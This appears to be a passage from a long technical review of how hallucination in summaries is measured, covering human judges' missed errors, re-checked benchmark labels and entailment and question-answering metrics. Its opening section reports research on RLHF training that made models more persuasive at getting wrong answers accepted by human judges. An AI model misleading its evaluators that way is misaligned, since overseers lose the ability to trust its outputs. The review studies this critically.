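Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They went through the code and found that the reward models received only the question, the two choices and the argument, not the passage. The models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but not for matching the text.

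The model in training wasn't given much of the passage either, because the code cut it off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and in about 86% to 88% of cases they lacked enough information to answer the questions. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to argue well.

A follow-up experiment repeated the training with general preferences, but gave both models the full passage and used a newer Llama model prompted to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. With the same newer model and prompt but the shortened passages, accuracy barely rose above chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full text.

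Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues said they left the information out deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long text either. But the original paper doesn't mention the omission and presents the training as a standard form of RLHF. The objection is convincing on that point. The experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF, with the source available, makes a model misleading without making it more accurate.

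The objection weakens the result about human judges less, because they had the passage and still accepted many more wrong answers once the arguments had become more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with human judges, so nobody knows whether their more accurate model's errors would also have been harder for people to catch.

InstructGPT falls between the two set-ups. Its reward model scored each output together with the prompt, which contained the source, so it could in principle learn to penalize invented content, but only where labelers had noticed it.

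### Pointing judges to possible flaws

If people miss errors because they don't know where to look, a list of possible errors should help. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Labelers read a passage of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens and a summary of one topic in it, then listed every flaw they could find in the summary. Some labelers also saw eight criticisms of the summary written by a language model.

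For part of the test, other labelers had written summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, so the researchers knew what there was to find. Labelers without help found the flaw 27% of the time, and those with help found it 45% of the time. The 18-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points.

In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), labelers had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. Evaluating a summary takes people only about 10 minutes, according to the paper, so time pressure alone can't explain why they miss errors. But the 27% detection rate probably underestimates how often people catch ordinary hallucinations, because the writers had tried to hide these flaws. The labelers were also told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, and they were not asked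 specifically about made-up information.

Suggested criticisms could also persuade labelers to report flaws that don't exist. To check, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries which criticisms were valid. The writers judged 73% valid when labelers had no help and 71% when they had it. But labelers with help wrote more criticisms. The published figures imply that invalid criticisms per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

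Labelers found at least one flaw in 54% of the model's ordinary summaries without help and in 78% with help. The same model wrote the summaries in both cases, so the 24-point increase came from the judging conditions alone. Most of the model's criticisms were about missing content, and criticisms of accuracy increased only modestly, so these figures are not hallucination rates.

More recent experiments have looked at which kind of help works best for human judges. They mostly concern whether claims are true of the world, but the judges similarly have to compare a fluent statement with evidence.

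In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. Individual workers agreed with a careful set of labels 75.1% of the time, while an AI checker that could search the web agreed 87.7% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of the five or six people who rated each sentence raised human accuracy only to 80.6%. It would have reached about 90% if their mistakes had been independent. People evidently tended to get the same sentences wrong, so adding more judges can't fully make up for what one judge misses.

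The researchers then tried ten kinds of help on the sentences about which the AI checker was least sure. When people saw the checker's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better where the checker was right and no worse where it was wrong. The most accurate method overall, at 91.3%, used the checker's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used the judgments of people who saw this evidence. But as people became more practiced, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

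In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. In one study, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In another, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Spending time on checking therefore doesn't guarantee a better label, because people who expect an answer to be right may look mainly for evidence that supports it.

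For closed-domain work, these results favor showing judges the relevant source sentences and letting them decide. A suggested verdict may raise agreement between judges without making them more accurate, since they could all be following it.

### How missed errors change a measured rate

The earlier examples with OpenAI's rates allowed for missed errors but not for false alarms, which push a measured rate up. The *detection rate* is the share of hallucinated outputs that labelers flag, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of faithful outputs that they flag by mistake. Write *t* for the true hallucination rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The observed rate *o* combines hallucinated outputs that labelers caught with faithful ones that they wrongly flagged:

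*o* = *td* + (1 − *t*)*f*.

Solving for the true rate gives

*t* = (*o* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Epidemiologists use the same correction when a medical test misses some cases of a disease and gives false alarms in healthy people.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's labelers caught 70% of hallucinated outputs and wrongly flagged 5% of faithful ones. GPT-3's observed hallucination rate of 41% would then correspond to a true rate of (0.41 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 55%, and InstructGPT's 21% would become about 25%.

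The table also shows what would happen if labelers were worse at catching InstructGPT's errors because it is the more fluent model. The false-alarm rate is 5% throughout.

| Assumed detection rate for GPT-3 | Assumed detection rate for InstructGPT | True rate for GPT-3 | True rate for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 55% | 25% |
| 70% | 50% | 55% | 36% |
| 70% | 34% | 55% | 55% |

If judges detect hallucinations equally well in both models' outputs, InstructGPT's improvement is larger than it appears. Its true hallucination rate is 56% below GPT-3's, compared with 49% for the observed rates, because false alarms make up a larger share of a low observed rate than of a high one. If detection falls to 50% for InstructGPT alone, the improvement shrinks to 36%. It disappears only if detection falls to about 34%, less than half the detection rate for GPT-3.

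A fall that large seems unlikely. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, judges did not accept 59% of wrong answers before RLHF and 35% after it, a smaller relative drop, even with long passages and a reward model that had no access to the text. The assertive outputs in Hosking and colleagues' study did produce a larger drop, but the researchers had asked for that tone. InstructGPT probably did hallucinate less often than GPT-3, but the two percentages make the size of the improvement look much more certain than it is.

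False alarms matter most when hallucinations are rare, because they may then make up most of the measured rate. OpenAI's model with supervised fine-tuning alone had an observed hallucination rate of 7.8%. If labelers caught 70% of hallucinations, the true rate would be about 11% with no false alarms, and about 4% if they wrongly flagged 5% of faithful outputs. A false-alarm rate of 10% would imply a negative true rate, so the actual false-alarm rate must have been lower.

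The correction also makes a rate less precise. Dividing by 0.65 increases the earlier margin of error for GPT-3 from 5 points to nearly 8, even if the assumed detection and false-alarm rates are exactly right. Those rates are themselves estimates, and they vary with the kind of output. Labelers may catch an invented name more easily than an exaggerated claim, or overlook one bad sentence in an otherwise good summary.

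Researchers can mix outputs with known labels into the ordinary work to estimate how often labelers miss errors and how often they raise false alarms. Planted errors are simple to produce, but they may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. Carefully rechecking a random sample of the model's outputs avoids this problem. The sample needs to include outputs the labelers passed as well as those they flagged, because rechecking only flagged outputs would find the false alarms but none of the missed errors.

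## Re-checking the human labels in benchmarks

A *benchmark* for hallucination detection is a collection of outputs with published labels. Researchers score a detector by how often it agrees with those labels, so a detector loses points for a correct judgment when the label is wrong. Several teams have rechecked the labels, and each found a substantial number of errors. Annotators had approved many outputs that contain unsupported statements and had also rejected statements that the source supports.

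In *Averaging Bias* (August 2026), Zhang and colleagues propose that the wrongly approved outputs got through because annotators who give one label to a whole summary approve it if most of its sentences are faithful, instead of following the strict rule. They found real errors in approved summaries, but their evidence that this averaging led to the approvals is much weaker, partly because about 90% of the labels they analyzed did not come from people.

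### Comparing the minimum with the mean

A direct test would have the same people label both whole summaries and single sentences. Zhang and colleagues had only one label per summary, so they used five language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to judge the sentences. Their test has four steps:

1. Software splits each summary into sentences.
2. Each model reads the source and one sentence at a time, and outputs 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful.
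3. For each summary, the researchers take the minimum of these values, which is the strict rule, and the mean, which gives partial credit.
4. Across all summaries in a benchmark, they calculate how closely the minimum and the mean each track the human label. They use the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none.

In this invented example, two annotators judge four three-sentence summaries whose sentences already have correct labels. The lenient annotator approves a summary if at least two of its sentences are faithful.

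| Sentence labels | Minimum | Mean | Strict annotator | Lenient annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The strict annotator's labels correlate at 1.00 with the minimum and 0.77 with the mean, while the lenient annotator's correlate at 0.58 and 0.89. Labels that correlate better with the mean than with the minimum therefore suggest a lenient annotator, provided the sentence labels are accurate.

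Zhang and colleagues ran the test on four benchmarks. The last two columns give the correlations for the largest of the five models, Qwen3-32B.

| Benchmark | Summaries | Models for which the mean fitted better | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news) | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AggreFact-Other (mostly answers based on documents) | 644 | 5 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| DiverSumm (long summaries of reports, papers and meetings) | 563 | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
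| HaluEval (news) | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

### How mistakes can imitate averaging

If the models made no mistakes and the annotators were strict, the minimum would always fit better. Suppose each summary has *M* sentences, each faithful with probability *p* independently of the others. The correlation with the minimum is then 1, and the correlation with the mean is

√[*M p*ᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + *p* + … + *p*ᴹ⁻¹)].

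For three-sentence summaries with 90% of sentences faithful, this comes to 0.95, so the minimum fits only slightly better. Model errors can easily reverse that advantage, because one false flag lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean by only a third. In this example, a model that mislabels 15% of sentences would produce a correlation of 0.46 for the minimum and 0.48 for the mean, so the mean would fit better even though every annotator had followed the strict rule.

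Zhang and colleagues anticipated this problem and calculated how many mistakes the test can tolerate. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and by their calculation the other two benchmarks have no limit. To measure the actual error rates, one annotator labeled every sentence in 25 summaries from each benchmark. The models differed from the annotator on 10% to 29% of the usable sentences, and each rate was below the limit for its benchmark.

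The researchers also state that the 95% confidence intervals for these rates stay below the limits, but in their table, the intervals for all five models on AggreFact-CNN extend past 17.5%, to between 22% and 26%. With samples this small, mistakes by the models could account for the result on that benchmark.

The test also can't distinguish annotators who average over sentences from those who miss errors. If annotators apply the strict rule but notice only half of the unfaithful sentences, they will approve half of the summaries with one unfaithful sentence and a quarter of those with two, so their labels will partly track the number of unfaithful sentences. If 70% of sentences are faithful and each summary has three, the minimum of perfect sentence labels would have a correlation of only 0.57 with these annotators' labels, and the mean 0.59. This explanation is plausible because, in experiments,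 human judges often miss errors they have been told to look for. Reminding annotators of the strict rule would improve the labels only if they had been averaging.

### Where the labels came from

HaluEval gives the largest and most precise difference between the mean and the minimum, but its summarization labels are not human judgments. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) started from 10,000 CNN/DailyMail news articles and their existing summaries. ChatGPT wrote two hallucinated versions of each summary and then chose the more plausible one. The summaries were labeled by where they came from, with the existing ones counted as faithful and ChatGPT's as hallucinated. People labeled only a separate part of the benchmark, made up of 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general requests.

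The HaluEval result therefore can't show how annotators combine sentences, because no annotator judged these summaries. Zhang and colleagues describe HaluEval's construction in an appendix but still count it as evidence about human labels. The mean may fit HaluEval better because of flaws in the supposedly faithful summaries. CNN/DailyMail summaries sometimes end with a stray line of website text, such as a link to another story. One such line sets the minimum sentence score to 0 and leaves the mean high, but the summary is still labeled "faithful".

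In AggreFact-Other, the only other benchmark on which all five models agreed, the software had cut many texts into fragments, and the annotator could label only 28 of 61 sampled sentences. Only about 4% of the sampled texts contained both faithful and unfaithful sentences, but the models classified 47% of texts as mixed in this way. The minimum and the mean differ only for mixed texts. Zhang and colleagues think the models were often right where they differed from the annotator, but accept that the fragments inflated the 47% figure.

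Also, for two of the five models, the maximum sentence score fitted the human labels better than the mean did. The maximum is 1 if just one sentence is faithful. No sensible annotator would approve a text on that basis, so the correlations on this benchmark are a poor guide to how annotators judged the texts.

On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the mean fitted better for only three models, and most of the differences were small. Only about 580 of the 1,580 summaries in these two benchmarks clearly come from collections in which people scored the summary as a whole. For most of the others, annotators marked individual sentences or errors, and researchers later combined the marks into one label. Annotators who mark each error separately may miss some, but they don't make an overall judgment in which errors could be averaged out.

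The small differences don't rule out that the annotators averaged, either. When Zhang and colleagues simulated DiverSumm with 40% of labels based on averaging, the minimum and the mean fitted equally well. Averaging remains a reasonable hypothesis, but these data don't establish it.

### Errors in approved summaries

A manual check in the same paper gives better evidence that some labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues selected summaries labeled faithful in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. For up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark, an annotator checked the sentences that all five had flagged against the source.

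| Benchmark | Summaries labeled faithful that all five models flagged | Reviewed sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

Some of the confirmed errors are substantial. One summary says Barcelona is six points clear, but the article says the team's manager is six games from winning the title. Other errors are harmless leftover text, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news," which is technically unsupported but which an annotator could reasonably have ignored.

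The samples are very small, so the 50% for DiverSumm is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The annotator, one of the paper's authors, did not see the models' labels but could have guessed them, because all five models had flagged every sentence the annotator judged. Still, most of the confirmed errors are easy to verify. If the HaluEval sample is typical, roughly one in eight of that benchmark's "faithful" summaries contains an unsupported statement.

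Zhang and colleagues also repeated the analysis within sentences. They took about 10,000 sentences with human labels from two other collections and had a language model split each into its separate claims, about five per sentence. The mean again fitted better for all five models on both collections. But when they reviewed 20 approved sentences in which all five models had flagged a claim, they confirmed an error in only nine. One of the nine claims unanimous support where the source says "the ayes have it". False flags could therefore explain much of this result.

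*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-checked RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues' collection of labeled answers, summaries and business descriptions, and found many errors that the original annotation had missed. A language model audited the 2,675 outputs that researchers use to test detectors. It disagreed with the original annotation on 1,546 of them, and two of the paper's authors reviewed each of these. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the old ones. Yu and colleagues also checked 70 outputs on which the model and the original annotation agreed, and more than 98% of those annotations were correct.

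An earlier re-check of 408 RAGTruth outputs raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Different marking rules may explain part of the increase, but the original annotators, who agreed closely with each other, evidently missed many of the same errors.

### Disputes between models and labels

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (May 2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues reviewed only disputed labels. They gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash the news summaries from two benchmarks, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each model explained its verdict and quoted the first hallucinated words it found. At least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label on 41 of the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 of the 1,600 in SummEval.

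Two authors reviewed all 41 disputes from QAGS-C and the first 100 from SummEval. Going by the published percentages, they overturned 22 of the 41 labels and 78 of the 100. That is about 9% of all labels in QAGS-C and at least 5% in SummEval. Most of the changes were from faithful to hallucinated, meaning the original annotators had missed a problem.

Scoring against the new labels raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS-C from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. For SummEval, Atasoy and colleagues estimate gains of 2.3 points for GPT-5 Mini and 3.8 for Gemini. These estimates are inconsistent with the paper's own counts, because the gains would have been about 6 and 11 points if the 142 unreviewed disputes had been resolved in the same proportions as the first 100.

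Part of any such gain comes from the method itself. When both models disagree with a label, changing it raises both scores, and keeping it leaves them unchanged. Labels that the models already agreed with were not reviewed. If the adjudicators had decided each of the 41 disputes in QAGS-C by coin toss, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy would have risen by about 5 points on average, more than it actually did. Gemini gained over twice what coin tosses would have given it. A higher score after such a review is therefore weak evidence that a model is better than previously thought, unless the reviewers' decisions are reliable.

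Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, allowed for labels that are neither right nor wrong. They collected 1,749 statements from 14 benchmarks, each with a document that might support it. They kept the cases in which at least one of four language models disagreed with the label and in which three automatic checks of the model's reasoning found no fault. Two people then reviewed each of the remaining 344 cases:

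- In 117 cases, or 6.7% of the whole collection, the label was wrong.
- In 159 cases, or 9.1%, the right label was debatable.
- In 68 cases, the model was wrong.

Many of the debatable cases raise the same issues as the disputes over definitions. One depends on knowing that the "Red Devils" are the football club Manchester United. Others involve rounding, words with two meanings, or a document that leaves something out. The reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of cases. Seo and colleagues had already filtered out about 42% of the examples as too unclear to verify, so these shares don't describe the original benchmarks.

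The corrections mostly went in the opposite direction from those in the May 2026 study. According to the published totals, at least about 70 of the 117 wrong labels had marked a supported statement as unsupported. Annotators can evidently be too strict as well as too lenient, and averaging could explain only the lenient errors.

Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the debatable cases and scored nine models again. They used macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported statements. Four of the results were:

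| Model | Score before (rank) | Score after (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) |
| MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) |
| OpenAI's o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) |

This comparison excludes the four models used to help find the disputed labels. That removes the most obvious bias, but general-purpose language models often make similar judgments, so o1 would probably have disagreed with many of the same labels. On the debatable cases, o1 scored 9.4 against the original labels and MiniCheck scored 30.9, so removing those cases was bound to help o1 more. The new ranking may be more accurate, but it also favors models similar to those used to select labels for review.

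### Whether a model's reasoning sways the reviewers

In the May 2026 study, the adjudicators saw the original label and both models' explanations before they decided. They also used their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five votes decided the label, with one each from the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators. When both models disagreed with the original label and the adjudicators were split, the vote went against it three to two.

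The results by type of dispute are consistent with the models' explanations having influenced the adjudicators. When a model had called a summary hallucinated and quoted the words at fault, the adjudicators sided with it in 16 of 17 disputes on QAGS-C and 56 of 61 on SummEval. When the model had found no hallucination, and so had nothing to quote, they sided with it in 6 of 24 disputes on QAGS-C and 22 of 39 on SummEval. The quotes may have swayed the adjudicators, or may just have helped them find real errors. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations could have influenced the decisions, but they had no comparison group that judged without seeing the explanations.

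Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* by having two experts review disputed labels without seeing the original labels or the models' verdicts. They also used language models to find suspicious labels, in four datasets that include the summaries Maynez and colleagues had labeled. Based on the published percentages, the experts overturned about 84 of 182 disputed labels, or 46%, compared with 54% and 78% in the May 2026 study. The datasets and models differ, so this comparison can't measure the effect of seeing the explanations.

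The blind review still found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the examples, depending on the dataset, so influence from explanations can't account for all the label errors that researchers have found with the help of language models. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while a smaller model trained on the original datasets fell from second place to eighth out of nine.

Experiments on other tasks show that model suggestions can have a large effect on human labels. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators assigned topics to transcripts. Their labels matched a language model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions. Crowd workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also leaned towards a model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task. Some of this shift may be improvement, because suggestions can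 help annotators notice things they missed.

Fact-checking experiments include cases where the model is wrong, so they can distinguish when its assistance helps people from when it misleads them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 crowd workers checked claims faster with a model's explanations than with a search engine and about as accurately overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect answers, although noticing an inconsistency in an explanation made them more cautious.

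A more recent user study, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), found no increase in over-reliance when people saw explanations. Participants could also look at the evidence, and often used it to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Adjudicators of summaries have the source, which may protect them in the same way if they go back and read it.

The size of the effect on benchmark labels is still unknown. Researchers could measure it by giving some adjudicators only the source and the summary, giving others the models' explanations as well, and comparing how often each group overturns the same labels.

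## Automatic metrics based on entailment and question answering

Careful human labeling is slow. The medical students who checked doctors' patient summaries took about 18 minutes on each one. Researchers who compare many systems, and companies that want to check every answer before a customer sees it, need software to measure faithfulness.

Most automatic metrics for closed-domain hallucination use either entailment or question answering. Entailment metrics estimate whether the source entails each sentence of a summary. Question-answering metrics generate questions from the summary and compare the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. Both work better than counting the words that the summary and source share, but their measured performance depends heavily on which summaries they are tested on and on the cutoff between "faithful" and "unfaithful".

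### Why counting shared words doesn't work

The standard automatic measure of summary quality was long ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with a *reference summary* written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. The usual score is

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference).

Suppose the reference for the tower article is "The operator expects to reopen the tower on Wednesday." If only identical words count as shared, two possible summary sentences score as follows:

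| Summary sentence | Faithful? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator expects to reopen the tower on Friday. | No | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Wednesday is the expected reopening date. | Yes | 0.27 | 0 |

If a nine-word sentence gives the wrong day, ROUGE counts only one word as a mismatch, because it gives "Wednesday" no more weight than "the". Real errors can be just as small. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of faithfulness metrics, includes a summary that gives Phyllis Schlafly's age at death as 87, when the article says 92. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, point out that adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but keeps nearly all of its words.

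References can also contain information that the source lacks, as they often do in XSum, and ROUGE then gives a higher score to a summary that adds the same information. Computing ROUGE against the source avoids this problem but improves the metric little. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) found a correlation of only about 0.13 between these scores and human judgments of faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail, and no significant correlation on XSum. K-Precision, the overlap measure for answers, has the same weakness.

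### Teaching a model with artificial errors

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text entails another. Most early training data consisted of pairs of single sentences, and models trained on it did badly with whole articles. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tested one such model on sentences from real summaries, and it scored about 52%, where guessing would score 50%.

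They had no large collection of labeled summaries to train on, so they generated labeled examples automatically. Their program took a sentence from a news article and either kept it or translated it into another language and back, which rewords it without changing the meaning much. It labeled these versions "consistent". To create inconsistent versions, the program swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added or removed "not". For example, it could change the last sentence of the tower article to "The operator expects to reopen the tower on Monday", taking "Monday" from the first sentence.

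FactCC, a model trained on about a million of these examples, scored 74% on the same real sentences. A version of FactCC caught the false claim that "Angela Moore was back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren." In the article, the blues musician B.B. King was resting at home, and Moore was the publicist who told reporters about it.

Most of the errors FactCC misjudged were violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to produce with a simple rule. The swaps also take every replacement name or number from the same article, so they teach the model about intrinsic hallucinations but not about additions such as "Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower." Additions make up most of the unsupported content in XSum summaries. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) likewise found that simple artificial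 errors don't reflect the errors systems make on XSum.

### Comparing sentences in pairs

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) returned to ordinary entailment models but gave them one pair of sentences at a time, like the pairs in the models' training data. In the paper's example, the last of three summary sentences has no support in the source. An entailment model put the probability of entailment at 0.91 when given the full source and summary, but when given sentence pairs, it found no source sentence that supported the last summary sentence.

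Here is how the method would work on a three-sentence summary of the tower article. The probabilities are invented.

| Source sentence | "High winds shut the Eiffel Tower on Monday." | "A sign injured two people." | "The operator expects to reopen the tower on Friday." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong winds closed the tower on Monday | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| It opened in 1899 and stands beside the Seine | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
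| A falling sign hurt two visitors | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| The operator expects to reopen it on Wednesday | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| **Highest value** | **0.97** | **0.95** | **0.03** |

The method keeps the highest value in each column, since one supporting sentence is enough, and then averages these values. If *E*ᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, and the summary has *N* sentences, then

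score = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ.

Here the score is (0.97 + 0.95 + 0.03) / 3, or 0.65.

The table shows which sentence is false, but averaging the scores partly hides it. A ten-sentence summary with nine sentences at 0.97 and one at 0.03 would score 0.88. Taking the minimum would follow the strict rule and give both summaries 0.03, but a single mistake by the model would affect the score more. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if human labels for whole summaries partly reflect the average sentence, a metric can rank highly by averaging too, without checking more strictly.

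A second version, SummaC-Conv, is less sensitive to a single extreme value. For each summary sentence, it counts how many of the probabilities fall into each of 50 equal ranges between 0 and 1. A small trained layer then turns these counts into a score. Laban and colleagues trained this layer on 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples. The summary's score is still the average of its sentence scores.

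Comparing sentence pairs can produce false alarms when a summary sentence combines information from different parts of the source. "The tower closed on Monday and is expected to reopen on Wednesday" is faithful, but no single sentence of the article entails it. Laban and colleagues tried dividing the source into two-sentence blocks, which made almost no difference to the overall score. Such blocks wouldn't help in this example because the two facts are in the article's first and last sentences, which would fall in different blocks.

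Entailment models can also miss errors when two texts share a topic. In an example from Durmus and colleagues, a source sentence says health inspectors found that staff at a hospital in Wrexham were under "considerable pressure". The summary says inspectors rated a ward there "inadequate" after finding patients at risk of harm. An older entailment model gave the summary an entailment score of 73%. Durmus and colleagues suggest that such models may rely on shared words instead of meaning.

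### Training on claims that need several sentences

Later checkers relied on larger or better-designed training data. AlignScore (2023) has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a family of checkers trained on at most 35,000 new examples, less than 1% as many. One of them started from AlignScore's trained model.

MiniCheck was designed for sentences that make several claims at once. In one example, a summary says that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the source disagrees about labor problems but says of the weather, "I understand." Of the summary sentence's four claims, only the claim that experts disagree with the airlines about the weather is wrong.

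To build training examples, GPT-3.5 first split a human-written statement into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only in combination. If the fact is George Harrison's age when *Wonderwall Music* came out, one sentence could give his date of birth and the other the album's release date. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all of the sentences and other documents that each left one sentence out. Without the release date, a reader cannot work out Harrison's age, so the label changes to "unsupported" even though the rest of the document is much the same.

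A second set of examples started from real documents. GPT-4 summarized part of a document in one sentence, the program deleted one source sentence at a time, and GPT-4 checked which facts still had support.

Three of the researchers checked 80 of the resulting examples and found that about 79% of the labels were right, compared with 85% to 88% for a typical person working alone. The examples still helped the best MiniCheck model, whose balanced accuracy (defined below) fell from 74.7% to 59.9% without them.

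### Comparing answers instead of sentences

Question-answering metrics check a summary in four steps:

1. Software picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, such as "Friday".
2. A language model writes a question that each phrase answers, such as "When does the operator expect to reopen the tower?"
3. Another model answers the question from the source, in this case with "Wednesday".
4. The program compares the two answers, usually with the same F1 formula as ROUGE-1, and averages the results.

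For the three-sentence summary of the tower article, four of the questions might be:

| Question | Answer in the summary | Answer in the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did high winds shut? | the Eiffel Tower | the Eiffel Tower | 1 |
| When did high winds shut the Eiffel Tower? | Monday | Monday | 1 |
| Who did a sign injure? | two people | two visitors | 0.5 |
| When does the operator expect to reopen the tower? | Friday | Wednesday | 0 |

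The average is 0.63. The wrong day now scores zero on one question instead of counting as one wrong word in nine. But "two people" loses half a point for harmless rewording, a problem that Durmus and colleagues also noticed in their metric, FEQA.

In QAGS, from Wang and colleagues, the model answers each question from both the summary and the source, while FEQA uses the phrase from the summary directly as the summary's answer. The later QuestEval also generates questions from the source and checks whether the summary answers them. This rewards summaries that cover the important points, so QuestEval's score doesn't measure only faithfulness. A faithful summary could lose points for not mentioning that the injured visitors left hospital the same evening.

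In one of QAGS's examples, a summary of a rugby match says that Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season, but the article credits that try to Joel Moon. Both names appear in the article, so a check for names missing from the article would not catch the error. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" exposes it because the answer based on the summary differs from the answer based on the article.

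Question-answering metrics can miss errors in verbs or event descriptions because their questions are mostly about names and noun phrases. *TRUE* gives the example of an article reporting that French police interviewed the politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The summary instead says the claims were that she "worked illegally". A question-answering metric gave the summary a high score because most of the generated questions had the same answer in both texts.

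The method also depends on two models that make mistakes. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 of FEQA's questions. About 94% were mostly grammatical and matched the chosen phrase, but the answering model behaved correctly on only 78%. It sometimes answered questions that had no answer in the source or missed answers that were there, and it made more mistakes on long articles.

### The human judgments behind FEQA

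To test FEQA, Durmus and colleagues collected human judgments of sentences from several summarization systems. They excluded sentences that copied all or a continuous part of a source sentence, since these are usually faithful. Five people then judged whether each remaining sentence made sense, and nonsensical ones such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3" were removed. For each system on each dataset, people compared 200 of the meaningful sentences with the source.

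On CNN/DailyMail, an average of 64% to 70% of annotators judged a sentence faithful for three of the systems. For BERTSum, the newest system, the average was 95%. On XSum, the averages ranged from 39% to 61%. Annotators also agreed with each other less on XSum, which suggests that errors are harder to judge when a summary heavily rewords its source.

These figures cover only the sentences that remained after the researchers excluded two kinds of copying. On CNN/DailyMail, those two kinds accounted for about 70% of the pointer-generator's sentences. If all of these copied sentences were faithful, the 30% rate of negative judgments on the rest would correspond to about 9% across all its sentences.

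FEQA's correlation with the human judgments was 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum. No other metric in the comparison exceeded 0.14 on either. In its own test, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap measure, but only 0.17 on XSum. Asking more questions raised QAGS's correlation, but using a better question-answering model did not. The FEQA and QAGS tests used different summaries and different units, so they don't show which metric is better.

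### Balanced accuracy

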